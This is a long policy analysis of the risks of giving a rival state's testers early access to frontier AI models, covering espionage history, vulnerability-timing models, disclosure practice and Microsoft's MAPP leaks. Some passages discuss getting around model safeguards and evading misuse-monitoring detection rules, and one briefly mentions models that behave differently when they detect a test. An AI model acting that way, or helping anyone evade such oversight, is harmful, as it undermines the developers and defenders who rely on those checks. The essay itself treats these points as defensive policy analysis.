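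After the war, many scientists argued that the only real secret had been that an atomic bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. According to Wellerstein, generals such as Groves disagreed. They thought many practical techniques would be slow and expensive for a country starting from scratch to rediscover, and that secrecy was worthwhile even if it only delayed a rival or raised its costs. Both arguments have some force.

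Wellerstein points out that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the explosive material, and the Soviets had to figure out most of that for themselves. They also needed uranium, which intelligence could not provide. They got it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and used prisoners to mine it in Central Asia. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the programme.

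The Soviets built the hydrogen bomb without much help from spies. Fuchs had reported on one American meeting about it, but the ideas discussed there turned out to be misleading. In 1953 Soviet physicists tested a 400-kiloton bomb with a different design, and in 1955 they tested a more powerful one with features similar to the American design. By then they had the people and the industry to build the bomb, and an early look at an unfinished American idea would not have helped them much.

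### What East Germany gained by spying

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) tries to measure the value of stolen knowledge across a whole economy. It compares the information that East German informants sent home from the West between 1970 and 1989 with the gaps in total factor productivity between East and West Germany in different sectors. Total factor productivity is the output that workers and capital alone don't explain, so it partly reflects technology. If spying helped, the gaps should have narrowed more in sectors that received more useful information.

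Without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been an estimated 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German productivity was 50% of the West German level in 1989, it would have been about 43% without espionage. That is a large effect, but it took two decades of spying, and East Germany was still well behind.

A hint helps a competent rival much more than a weak one. A small number of high-quality reports produced most of the gains, and sectors whose technology was closer to West Germany's gained more. Holloway similarly concludes that Soviet physicists could make good use of American secrets about the bomb because they were already so advanced.

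The data are unusually complete. In a 2016 draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson describe them as covering the entire flow of information from East German informants, and they found that the result held across many versions of the analysis. But some uncertainty is unavoidable because productivity is hard to measure in a planned economy, where the state sets prices. East Germany may also have sent its best spies to the industries where it was already investing most, and statistical analysis cannot easily rule out every effect of that kind.

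The larger problem with applying the estimate to AI testing is that it combines everything the informants sent, whether a technical drawing or the news that a West German company had a better machine. A tester would mostly bring home that kind of news, and the study doesn't estimate its value separately.

### Why China struggled to copy stealth fighters

Stolen secrets have sometimes done little to help a rival catch up. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to imitate than weapons were a century ago. They compare Germany's rapid success in matching Britain's Dreadnought battleships before the First World War with China's long struggle to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with the help of global supply chains and extensive cyber espionage.

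Their two main reasons are that a country now needs a very advanced industrial and scientific base to use a foreign design, and that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that experienced engineers and organisations have it but can't fully write it down. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million. Each new part can interfere with others, and engineers can't learn from a drawing how to find and fix every conflict.

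The idea behind a technology can be public long before anyone else can build it. In the second part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli note that the principles of stealth were in print by 1962. Decades later, China was still behind in stealth and in other modern fighter technologies, such as engines and aerospace software.

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepted much of this but questioned how widely it applied. He argued in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that much of the military technology that spreads between countries is considerably easier to master than a stealth fighter. Gilli and Gilli replied in the first part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the general rise in complexity matters more than differences between types of innovation.

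AI doesn't fit either side's examples neatly. R1 matched o1 in 130 days, which looks more like the race to build battleships than the struggle to copy the F-22. One likely reason is that an imperfect AI model is still useful. Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. A model that fails at one programming task in five may still save its users a lot of work. Developers can also test a new model on thousands of problems in a day and quickly find its weaknesses.

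But training a frontier model now takes a lot of tacit knowledge, such as how to build good practice environments. Training R1 mainly required problems with checkable answers, and Guo and colleagues warn that their method is much harder to use on tasks such as writing, where no simple program can judge the result. A rival might therefore copy advances in mathematics or coding quickly but take much longer to copy others. A tester could tell the rival that those other advances existed, but not how to judge answers during training.

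### Ideas, chips or people?

Learning an idea early helps a rival catch up only if the lack of that idea is what's delaying it. Suppose a developer needs two months to work out a method and five months to get enough chips, and can do both at once. It can't start the main training run until the chips arrive, so working out the method instantly would save no time. If the chips took only one month, working out the method instantly would save a month.

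Guo and colleagues concluded that reasoning like R1's depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. OpenAI's announcement let competitors know that the effort was worthwhile but gave them none of these. A rival with few chips might still benefit from the news by moving chips to this work from a less promising project.

Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient architectures, which would help Chinese developers subject to American export controls. This is a good reason to worry about a tester learning how a model works, but a much weaker reason to worry about a tester learning that the model is good at chemistry.

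The leading Chinese laboratories seem less constrained by a shortage of skilled people, judging by R1. RAND acknowledges the argument that Chinese researchers will discover most American technical secrets sooner or later. So the rivals best able to use a hint are also the most likely to reach the same idea without it. A less advanced country might never find the idea alone, but it would struggle to turn a tester's report into a working model.

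RAND nevertheless thinks that a lead of a few months could be important, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. Goldstein and Salib explain this with the idea of "momentum". If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next generation, each step ahead is worth more than the last, and even a small delay can grow. A month's notice could then matter a lot to a developer with enough chips to act on it. Goldstein and Salib add that momentum is worth least when the competitors are almost level.

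### Who can use a few weeks' warning?

Suppose a rival's testers get a model 28 days before its release and report at once that it is much better at breaking into computer networks. The rival's developers start building something similar, which takes them 180 days. They finish 152 days after the American release instead of 180. They have gained up to four weeks, but by then everyone else has had the American model for five months.

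The rival's military planners need only 10 days to disconnect their most sensitive systems, bring in extra staff and change how they monitor their networks. With four weeks' notice, they finish 18 days before the release. Without the test, they would have started on release day and been exposed for the first 10 days. The notice therefore gives the planners enough time to finish all their preparations, while it shortens the developers' schedule only slightly.

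Planners can also use information about a capability they have no hope of matching soon. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviets knew from Fuchs how few atomic bombs the United States had after the war. It had nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947, too few to seriously threaten such a large country. Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe while their scientists were still years from a first test. A rival that knew an unreleased AI model was less dangerous than rumoured might likewise feel able to refuse a concession.

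The value of an early warning depends on its accuracy. A model that succeeds in a simulated attack may fail against real defences, and the test doesn't show how many copies of the model the host could run at once. The rival could disrupt its own networks with unnecessary precautions, or relax because its testers failed to bring out the model's best performance.

How much early warning harms the United States depends on how the rival uses it. The United States loses little if the rival uses those 18 days to protect hospitals and power stations from criminals, but the loss could be serious if the rival prepares an attack or protects military networks that American intelligence had hoped to enter.

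## Which findings lose their value if a rival learns them early?

Suppose a rival's testers learn an unreleased model's score on a chemistry exam and also use the model to find a flaw in a common web server. The developer will publish the score at launch, so the testers learn it only a few weeks early. The flaw is more useful because the rival can use it to break into other people's servers or repair its own, but only until someone else finds and fixes it.

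### Fragile and perishable information

*Fragile* information stops being useful to its holders once a rival learns it. If an American agency has a secret way into a Chinese network and China discovers it, Chinese engineers can close it. *Perishable* information helps whoever receives it early, but is worth much less after a known event, such as a software fix or a public release. The chemistry score is perishable but not fragile, because the developer's model works just as well after a rival has read the score.

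When a rival learns a fragile secret, the host loses an advantage it already had. Perishable information harms the host only if the rival can use it against the host before it expires.

A zero-day vulnerability, which is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, can be fragile and perishable. If the National Security Agency is secretly exploiting a flaw in a program that both countries run, and a Chinese tester finds the same flaw, China can repair its own copies so the agency can no longer exploit it there. China can also attack American copies until someone repairs them.

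Military writers don't always separate "perishable" from "fragile". Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020) uses "perishable" for fragile capabilities, which a state hides so that they will still work in a war.

### Which secrets can a state afford to reveal?

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe "clandestine capabilities", which may not work at all once an adversary knows about them. They contrast these with weapons like a new tank, which still works if the enemy hears about it. A government has trouble using a clandestine capability to deter anyone, because an adversary has no reason to fear it while it is hidden and can start on a countermeasure once the government proves it exists.

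Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that revealing a clandestine military capability can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, when it wants to influence what its rival builds. Scholars had mostly concluded that states would keep such capabilities secret. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it and doubts that the rival could counter it. At the extremes, Austin Long said in International Security's podcast *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), a state can talk freely about a capability that is one of many and would take years to counter, but should never mention one that is unique and easy to counter.

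The main example is American tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, this gave the United States warning of Soviet war plans that it could hardly get any other way. American officials thought the Soviets could easily respond, so they kept it secret until John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, told the Soviets. The Soviet navy then built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines near home, where it could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. By the 1980s, American admirals were telling Congress about their renewed success because they had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines.

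Flaws in software can usually be fixed much faster than flaws in a submarine. If American agencies use an unreleased model to find ways into Chinese networks, Chinese testers with the same model could find many of the same flaws and fix them. Nobody outside those agencies knows how much they would lose. The loss would be small if they had plenty of other ways in, but large if a particular flaw was their only route to an important target.

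It also matters whether a rival gets the model or just the results. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes, as Brodie does, that a state can reveal a capability while hiding the technical details. Publishing a test score does the same. Readers of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview learned that the model could break into computer systems, but not which flaws it had found in the software they used. A tester with an account can use the model to look for those flaws.

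A rival that learns of a capability may copy it as well as defend against it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a reply to Green and Long, discusses this spread of the technology itself. A secret that is hard to counter may still be unsafe to reveal if it is easy to imitate.

### When should a state use a secret flaw?

A state that finds a flaw in a rival's software can use it now or save it for a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple mathematical model of that choice. They call any means of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers a "resource" and describe it with two probabilities:

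- *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it.
- *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does use it.

The owner knows how much is at stake today, but knows only the odds of larger or smaller stakes in future. Its policy is therefore a threshold, *T*, the lowest stakes at which it will use the resource. The value of the resource, *V*, is

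*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

Here *s* is the current stakes and *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the owner uses the resource. The discount rate, *w*, makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain today. The first half of the equation covers the years when the stakes are high enough. The owner collects the gain and keeps the resource with probability *S*. The second half covers the years when the owner waits and keeps it with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives

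*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) ÷ [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die and a discount rate of 0.9. Suppose a resource has a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, and its owner uses it on a roll of 3 or more. The chance of such a roll is 4 in 6 and the average gain is 4.5, so the numerator is 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the value is about 5.8, and no other threshold gives a higher one.

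The best policy changes a great deal with the two probabilities:

| Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 (always use it) | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 (always use it) | 12.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |

An owner should use a resource at once if it probably won't last anyway, or if the victim is unlikely to notice, since the owner can then use it again. Waiting makes sense for a resource that will last until it is used, but not afterwards.

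Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, fits Axelrod and Iliev's model well. It relied on four zero-day flaws, and fixing any one of them might have stopped it, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The model predicts that attackers would use such a weapon as soon as they could, and they apparently did.

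A flaw that a rival finds during a pre-release test is also likely to have low persistence. The developer and its partners are searching the same software with the same model, and thousands more people will do so after launch. Axelrod and Iliev expected a similar effect from the growing trade in zero-day flaws. When more people search, someone else finds each flaw sooner, so whoever holds it has less reason to wait before using it.

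That is worrying because it suggests that early access would put pressure on a rival to attack early. But states also have reasons to hold back that a die can't represent, such as fear of retaliation. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that their model doesn't cover two sides that can each attack the other.

### What is six weeks with a flaw worth?

An illustrative calculation shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose a tester finds a flaw on the first day of a six-week head start. At the end of each week there is a probability *p* that the flaw still works. The first week counts in full, so the expected number of usable weeks is

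1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵ = (1 − *p*⁶) ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.9, the tester's government can expect about 4.7 usable weeks. If *p* is 0.5, it can expect about 2.0.

A twelve-week head start would raise the expected time to about 7.2 weeks for the longer-lasting flaw but leave it at about 2.0 weeks for the other. When defenders repair flaws quickly, it hardly matters how early the rival's testers get the model. A host that can't keep a rival out for long could therefore protect itself by speeding up repairs.

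The calculation measures how long a flaw lasts but not how much damage it can do. An attacker may gain more from one day inside a power company's control system than from a month inside a museum's website.

### The flaws that Mythos Preview found

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview, to get important software fixed before other models became as good at hacking. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

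Anthropic also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) tracks the repairs on a public dashboard. The May figures come from the *Project Glasswing* update and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
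|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still open tripled. Some of the candidate flaws will turn out to be false alarms, but outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them by November and confirmed that 94% were real.

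The two sets of figures aren't perfectly comparable because the May candidates came from Mythos Preview alone, while the November total includes other Claude models. Anthropic also stopped counting many duplicate reports in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

These numbers give a rough estimate of *p*. Maintainers fixed another 532 flaws between the two dates, a little over 23 weeks. If all 532 had been flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 65% of those still open on that date would have remained open in November, a weekly survival rate of about 0.98. The true rate may have been higher, because some repairs must have gone to newer reports, but maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone, which would make it lower. At 0.98, a tester with a six-week head start could expect about 5.7 usable weeks.

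Anthropic gave a much more encouraging figure in May, an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw. If that average held for all flaws, *p* would be about 0.5. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then, so the average presumably leaves out the many unfixed flaws, which would be a rival's main interest.

People are the main cause of the delay. Someone has to confirm each flaw, explain it to the maintainers and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a new Anthropic security product. Even after a fix is written, a flaw remains useful to an attacker until users install the fix, and the dashboard doesn't measure whether they have.

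Anthropic withholds the time-sensitive details of this information and publishes the rest. Its ledger lists a hash for each finding, a string of characters that anyone with the full description can calculate but no one can turn back into the description. Anthropic publishes only the hash and a date before it tells the maintainer, then adds the severity once it has sent the report. It names the affected project after the disclosure period ends, and readers can then check that the description matches the hash. A rival can count thousands of findings in the ledger but can't learn from it where any open flaw is.

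Anthropic plans to shorten the 90 days it currently gives maintainers before publishing a flaw's details. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to wait 30 days for serious ones and 45 for others, or until a fix comes out if that is sooner, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A tester who already knew about a flaw would then have less time before the public learned of it too. But if the maintainer misses the deadline, every attacker could learn of a flaw they can still exploit. Anthropic may extend the deadline in difficult cases.

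A rival's tester wouldn't normally see Anthropic's list of unfixed software flaws. The greater danger is that the tester could use the model to search the same software and build a similar list.

### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

Testers also look for ways around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack or a weapon. A rival's tester who finds a way around them could report it to the developer or keep it secret.

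A rival gains little from a weakness in the model's safeguards during the test, especially if its testers already have a version without safeguards. The weakness becomes useful at launch, when the rival's agents can open ordinary accounts and use it on the public model. The head start lasts from launch until the developer fixes the weakness.

Developers can sometimes make that repair much faster than the maintainers of open-source software can. One change to a closed model's filter protects every user at once, and the developer can study its logs to see how people are misusing the model. Because the developer can see every request, a weakness in the safeguards often has low stealth, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, and may not last long once a rival uses it heavily.

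Some weaknesses are harder to remove. Changing a filter may block one form of a request but miss another, and a stricter filter may stop legitimate security researchers from working. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. A tester who understood why a safeguard failed might also use that insight against the developer's next model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

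Monitoring accounts for misuse works partly because attackers don't know exactly what the developer looks for. If a rival's testers learned the detection rules, its agents could avoid triggering them, and the developer might not notice that its monitoring had become less effective. That could do more lasting harm than a rival finding a single way around a filter.

The developer benefits if the tester reports a weakness promptly. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered extending responsible disclosure to weaknesses in AI systems, as when researchers warn a software company about a flaw before they publish it. Responsible disclosure works with a rival's testers only if they report everything they find, and the developer can't easily tell whether they have.

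### Broken codes last longer

A weakness in cryptography can stay useful for much longer than a flaw in one program, because many programs may rely on the same algorithm and replacing it everywhere takes years. AI models found several such weaknesses in 2026. The models' developers published some in full and kept others almost entirely secret.

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, but it was still experimental, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

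The attack halved the strength of HAWK's keys, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. If a key should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving its strength reduces that to about 2⁶⁴, around 18 billion billion times fewer.

At the same time, Anthropic published a second attack, on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data private. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without putting any at risk. HAWK's designers and the American standards agency could then take the weakness in HAWK into account.

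A rival that had discovered the HAWK attack first might have kept it secret. If the United States had then adopted HAWK as a standard, the rival could have forged signatures for years. But someone else would probably have found the weakness before then. Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with limited human guidance, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). Experts also expect such problems in candidate standards and look closely for them. They once broke an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop.

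Anthropic and OpenAI were far more secretive on 5 December, when they announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

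Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). That explains why the companies treated this discovery differently from HAWK. Computers can't all switch to new algorithms at once, so a rival that knew the methods might have months or years to use them.

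If the weaknesses affect encryption, the harm could outlast the switch to new algorithms, because a state that has been recording coded messages could still read the old ones. It could do this on its own computers, where the victim would see nothing. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, high stealth and high persistence together make a resource extremely valuable and worth using immediately. If the weaknesses affect signatures, the danger mostly ends when people stop trusting the old signatures.

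Rivals still learned from the announcement that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which may encourage them to look. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Such press reports narrowed the search a little. The companies evidently thought the announcement was worth making despite the hint it gave rivals, because it would lead organisations to replace vulnerable algorithms sooner.

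A tester who used one of the unreleased models before 5 December might have received a better hint, or found the weakness directly. The companies say there is no immediate threat, so the tester's government would probably have needed to do more work before it could read anyone's messages. Even so, this is the most convincing recent example of knowledge that a host would want to keep from a rival's testers.

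### Findings that cost little to share

Most test results are much less sensitive. If a model scores 90% on a law exam, the developer will usually announce the score at launch and may be glad if the news gets out sooner. A rival can't use the score to attack anyone, and the model is just as good at law whether or not the rival knows it.

Developers also lose little by sharing many of the failures that testers find. A tester might discover that a model invents references, stops before finishing long tasks or behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. A rival could then check its own models for the same problem. That might make its products slightly better, but it could also prevent an accident that would harm people in both countries. If an attacker could deliberately trigger a failure in someone else's system, however, the developer should protect that information until a fix is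 ready, as it would for a software flaw.

Some results look harmless but give away a developer's plans. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that details about an internal model's family or its share of computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release. Competitors might then speed up their own work. The paper proposes telling auditors and regulators the model family first and publishing it after a short delay. This works well for information that soon loses its value, but not when the auditor works for the competitor.

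### Warnings that are worth more when shared

A safety warning is useful only if the people in danger hear it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a company or country that discovers that a new system could help criminals around the world. It may want to tell others, including competitors, so that they can reduce the danger. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed an open letter urging organisations to strengthen their systems while AI still gave defenders an advantage, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The signatories called this period "the defenders' window" and wanted as many organisations as possible to act on the warning.

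But competitors who see a warning about a dangerous model also learn that someone has built one. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A laboratory discovers a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish proof of it. Defenders respond by protecting their systems, and a rival, who can't see how advanced the laboratory is, decides whether to speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if the rival catches up, so it is more likely to keep quiet.

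An example with invented values illustrates this. Suppose 60% of laboratories that discover the danger are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks a laboratory has at least a 40% chance of being advanced. Either kind of laboratory gains 2.3 units from publishing a warning. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and a less advanced one loses 1. Preparing the warning also loses the laboratory between 0 and 10 units, with every amount in that range equally likely.

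If the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, an advanced laboratory expects to lose 1.5 units. It publishes only if the preparation costs less than 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8 units, which happens 8% of the time. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.5 units, so it publishes 18% of the time. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories is then

(0.6 × 8) ÷ (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 18) = 4.8 ÷ 12 = 40%.

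A warning is weaker evidence of a competitor's progress than a rival might first think, because the most advanced laboratories often stay silent. It leaves the rival with equal reason to speed up or not, so the rival has no reason to change its behaviour.

Suppose a government rewards laboratories for publishing, which raises the value of a warning from 2.3 to 3.45 units. Both kinds of laboratory publish 50% more often, but the rival now speeds up after 75% of warnings instead of 50%. Advanced laboratories still issue 40% of warnings, so an official who checked only what laboratories were publishing would not see that the race had intensified.

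Voluntary warnings can still make everyone safer. Ding shows that they reduce the expected risk of an accident if preventing one is the laboratory's only reason to publish, because the laboratory then publishes only when the protection is worth more to it than the harm from a faster race. But a large outside reward can make the laboratory publish even when the warning does more harm than good.

The evidence that rivals react in this way is limited. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI did report starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. But it was responding to rumours about mathematics rather than a safety warning, so the example shows only that a company can react quickly to news of a competitor's progress.

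A host could try to warn a rival about a flaw in a particular kind of hospital equipment, and explain how to repair it, without revealing how its model found the flaw. American companies have sometimes given Chinese firms early warning of software flaws so that the firms could fix them. Repairing the hospital equipment protects patients in both countries, although it may also close a route that one side's spies were using.

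### Could a rival find the same flaws itself?

People who think the danger from testers is exaggerated can point out that a rival's own models might find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. By September, OpenAI had announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Moonshot probably matched Mythos Preview in October.

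This objection is strongest for ordinary flaws, since Anthropic acknowledged in May that many models already on sale could find large numbers of them. It is weaker for the most sophisticated flaws and for turning a flaw into a working attack, where Mythos Preview was still well ahead.

Older evidence suggests that two groups rarely find the same flaw. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on the Chrome and Firefox browsers in which other people independently rediscovered about 3% to 5% of flaws over three years. But the people in that research searched in different ways. Two teams that run similar models on the same code will probably find the same flaws much more often.

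The rival gains an advantage only from flaws it would otherwise have missed. Suppose a tester finds 100 flaws, each with a 90% chance of remaining usable from one week to the next, and the rival's own models would have found 70 of them at the same time. The test then gives the rival 30 extra flaws for an average of about 4.7 weeks each, or 141 usable weeks in total. Counting all 100 flaws would overstate the gain at 469 weeks. The 30 extra flaws may still matter a great deal if they include the only way into an important network.

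A rival that wants to attack also has a reason to use its own model, because it can then search for flaws in secret. If it tests a developer's model instead, the developer's logs may show which program it is examining and what the model finds. The developer could then warn the program's maintainers and help them repair the flaw before the rival can use it. A rival looking for secret ways into American networks might therefore prefer a slightly weaker model of its own to a few weeks with a better one that the developer can monitor.

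## What happened when rivals were given early or privileged access before?

Companies and governments have let rivals examine sensitive technology or territory before. Since at least 2012, Microsoft has told Chinese security firms about flaws in its software shortly before releasing the fixes. A Russian laboratory examined the source code of a program that helps protect the Pentagon's networks. Russian aircraft photographed American territory under the Open Skies Treaty. In Britain, security experts spent years looking for weaknesses in equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

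The best evidence that early access can do harm comes from Microsoft's programme, although much of it is circumstantial. Open Skies is the best evidence that privileged access can add very little to what a rival already has.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 for companies that sell security software. When Microsoft releases a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't installed the fix yet. MAPP gives security companies information in advance so their products can block such attacks on the day the fix comes out. Microsoft sometimes includes proof-of-concept code, a short program that demonstrates the flaw, which security companies can use to test their products but attackers can adapt for real attacks.

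The Wire China (2025), a news magazine, counted at least 19 Chinese companies among the about 100 members of Microsoft's program for sharing security flaws early. Most members heard about a flaw 24 hours before Microsoft released the fix, and a smaller group heard up to two weeks before. China accounted for less than 2% of Microsoft's revenue, but Microsoft had users to protect there and wanted to keep doing business.

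### The leak Microsoft confirmed

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets people control a Windows computer over a network. Two days later, it found that someone had published code that exploited the flaw. Yunsun Wee, a Microsoft director, wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code's details appeared to match what the company had given MAPP members. The code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, according to SecurityWeek.

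In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security company, had broken its non-disclosure agreement, and expelled it from the programme (Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*). The announcement didn't explain how the information had become public or accuse the Chinese government of involvement, so it doesn't establish that a rival state benefited.

The damage was also limited. The code appeared after the fix, so customers who had installed the fix were safe. The code could crash a computer but not take control of it. The leak mainly saved attackers the work of figuring out the flaw from the fix.

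### The Exchange attacks of 2021

The next suspected leak involved Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, and did far more damage. According to a timeline by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021), attackers were already using flaws in the software on 3 January 2021. Two days later, DEVCORE, a security testing firm that had independently found some of the flaws, reported them to Microsoft. By 18 February, Microsoft planned to release the fixes on 9 March.

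On 23 February, Microsoft sent some MAPP members a warning that included proof-of-concept code, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by SecurityWeek. Three or four days later, the attackers went from choosing targets carefully to scanning the whole internet for vulnerable servers. Microsoft released the fixes early, on 2 March. By 5 March, at least 30,000 American organisations had backdoors on their servers.

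The attacks on Exchange servers began 51 days before Microsoft sent the warning to MAPP members, so a MAPP leak can't explain how they started. The suspicion of a leak concerns the second wave, because several security firms found that its tools resembled the code Microsoft had sent to members, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). HealthITSecurity's *APT Hackers Targeting Unpatched, On-Prem Microsoft Exchange Servers* reported that researchers at the security company ESET found several hacking groups using the flaws before Microsoft released the fix on 2 March. The researchers concluded that these groups could not have worked out the attack from the fix.

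But the original attackers could have shared their methods with the other groups. They may also have realised, without seeing Microsoft's warning, that time was running out. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver argued in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* that they broke into as many servers as they could because they knew or guessed that their method would soon be useless. They had some reason to guess this, because on 29 January the security company Trend Micro had published a post about break-ins through Exchange, although it blamed an older flaw.

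Weaver's explanation fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which an attacker has little reason to save a weapon that is about to stop working. It also suggests that giving attackers early notice of a fix can be dangerous even if they already know about the flaw, because they learn how long they have left to exploit it.

Microsoft said it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company, according to Gizmodo. It wouldn't tell the Journal whether any Chinese members had received the code. It later emerged that Microsoft had suspected at least two of them, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

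American prosecutors have since brought a suspect, Xu Zewei, to court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* announced charges against him over intrusions that allegedly included some of the Exchange attacks. A conviction would help establish who broke into the servers, but not necessarily where the attackers in the second wave got their tools.

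### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. In May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a weakness in it at a hacking competition in Berlin, and Microsoft prepared a fix for 8 July. It notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, up to 14 days before the fix, according to *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, a Reuters report in BusinessWorld.

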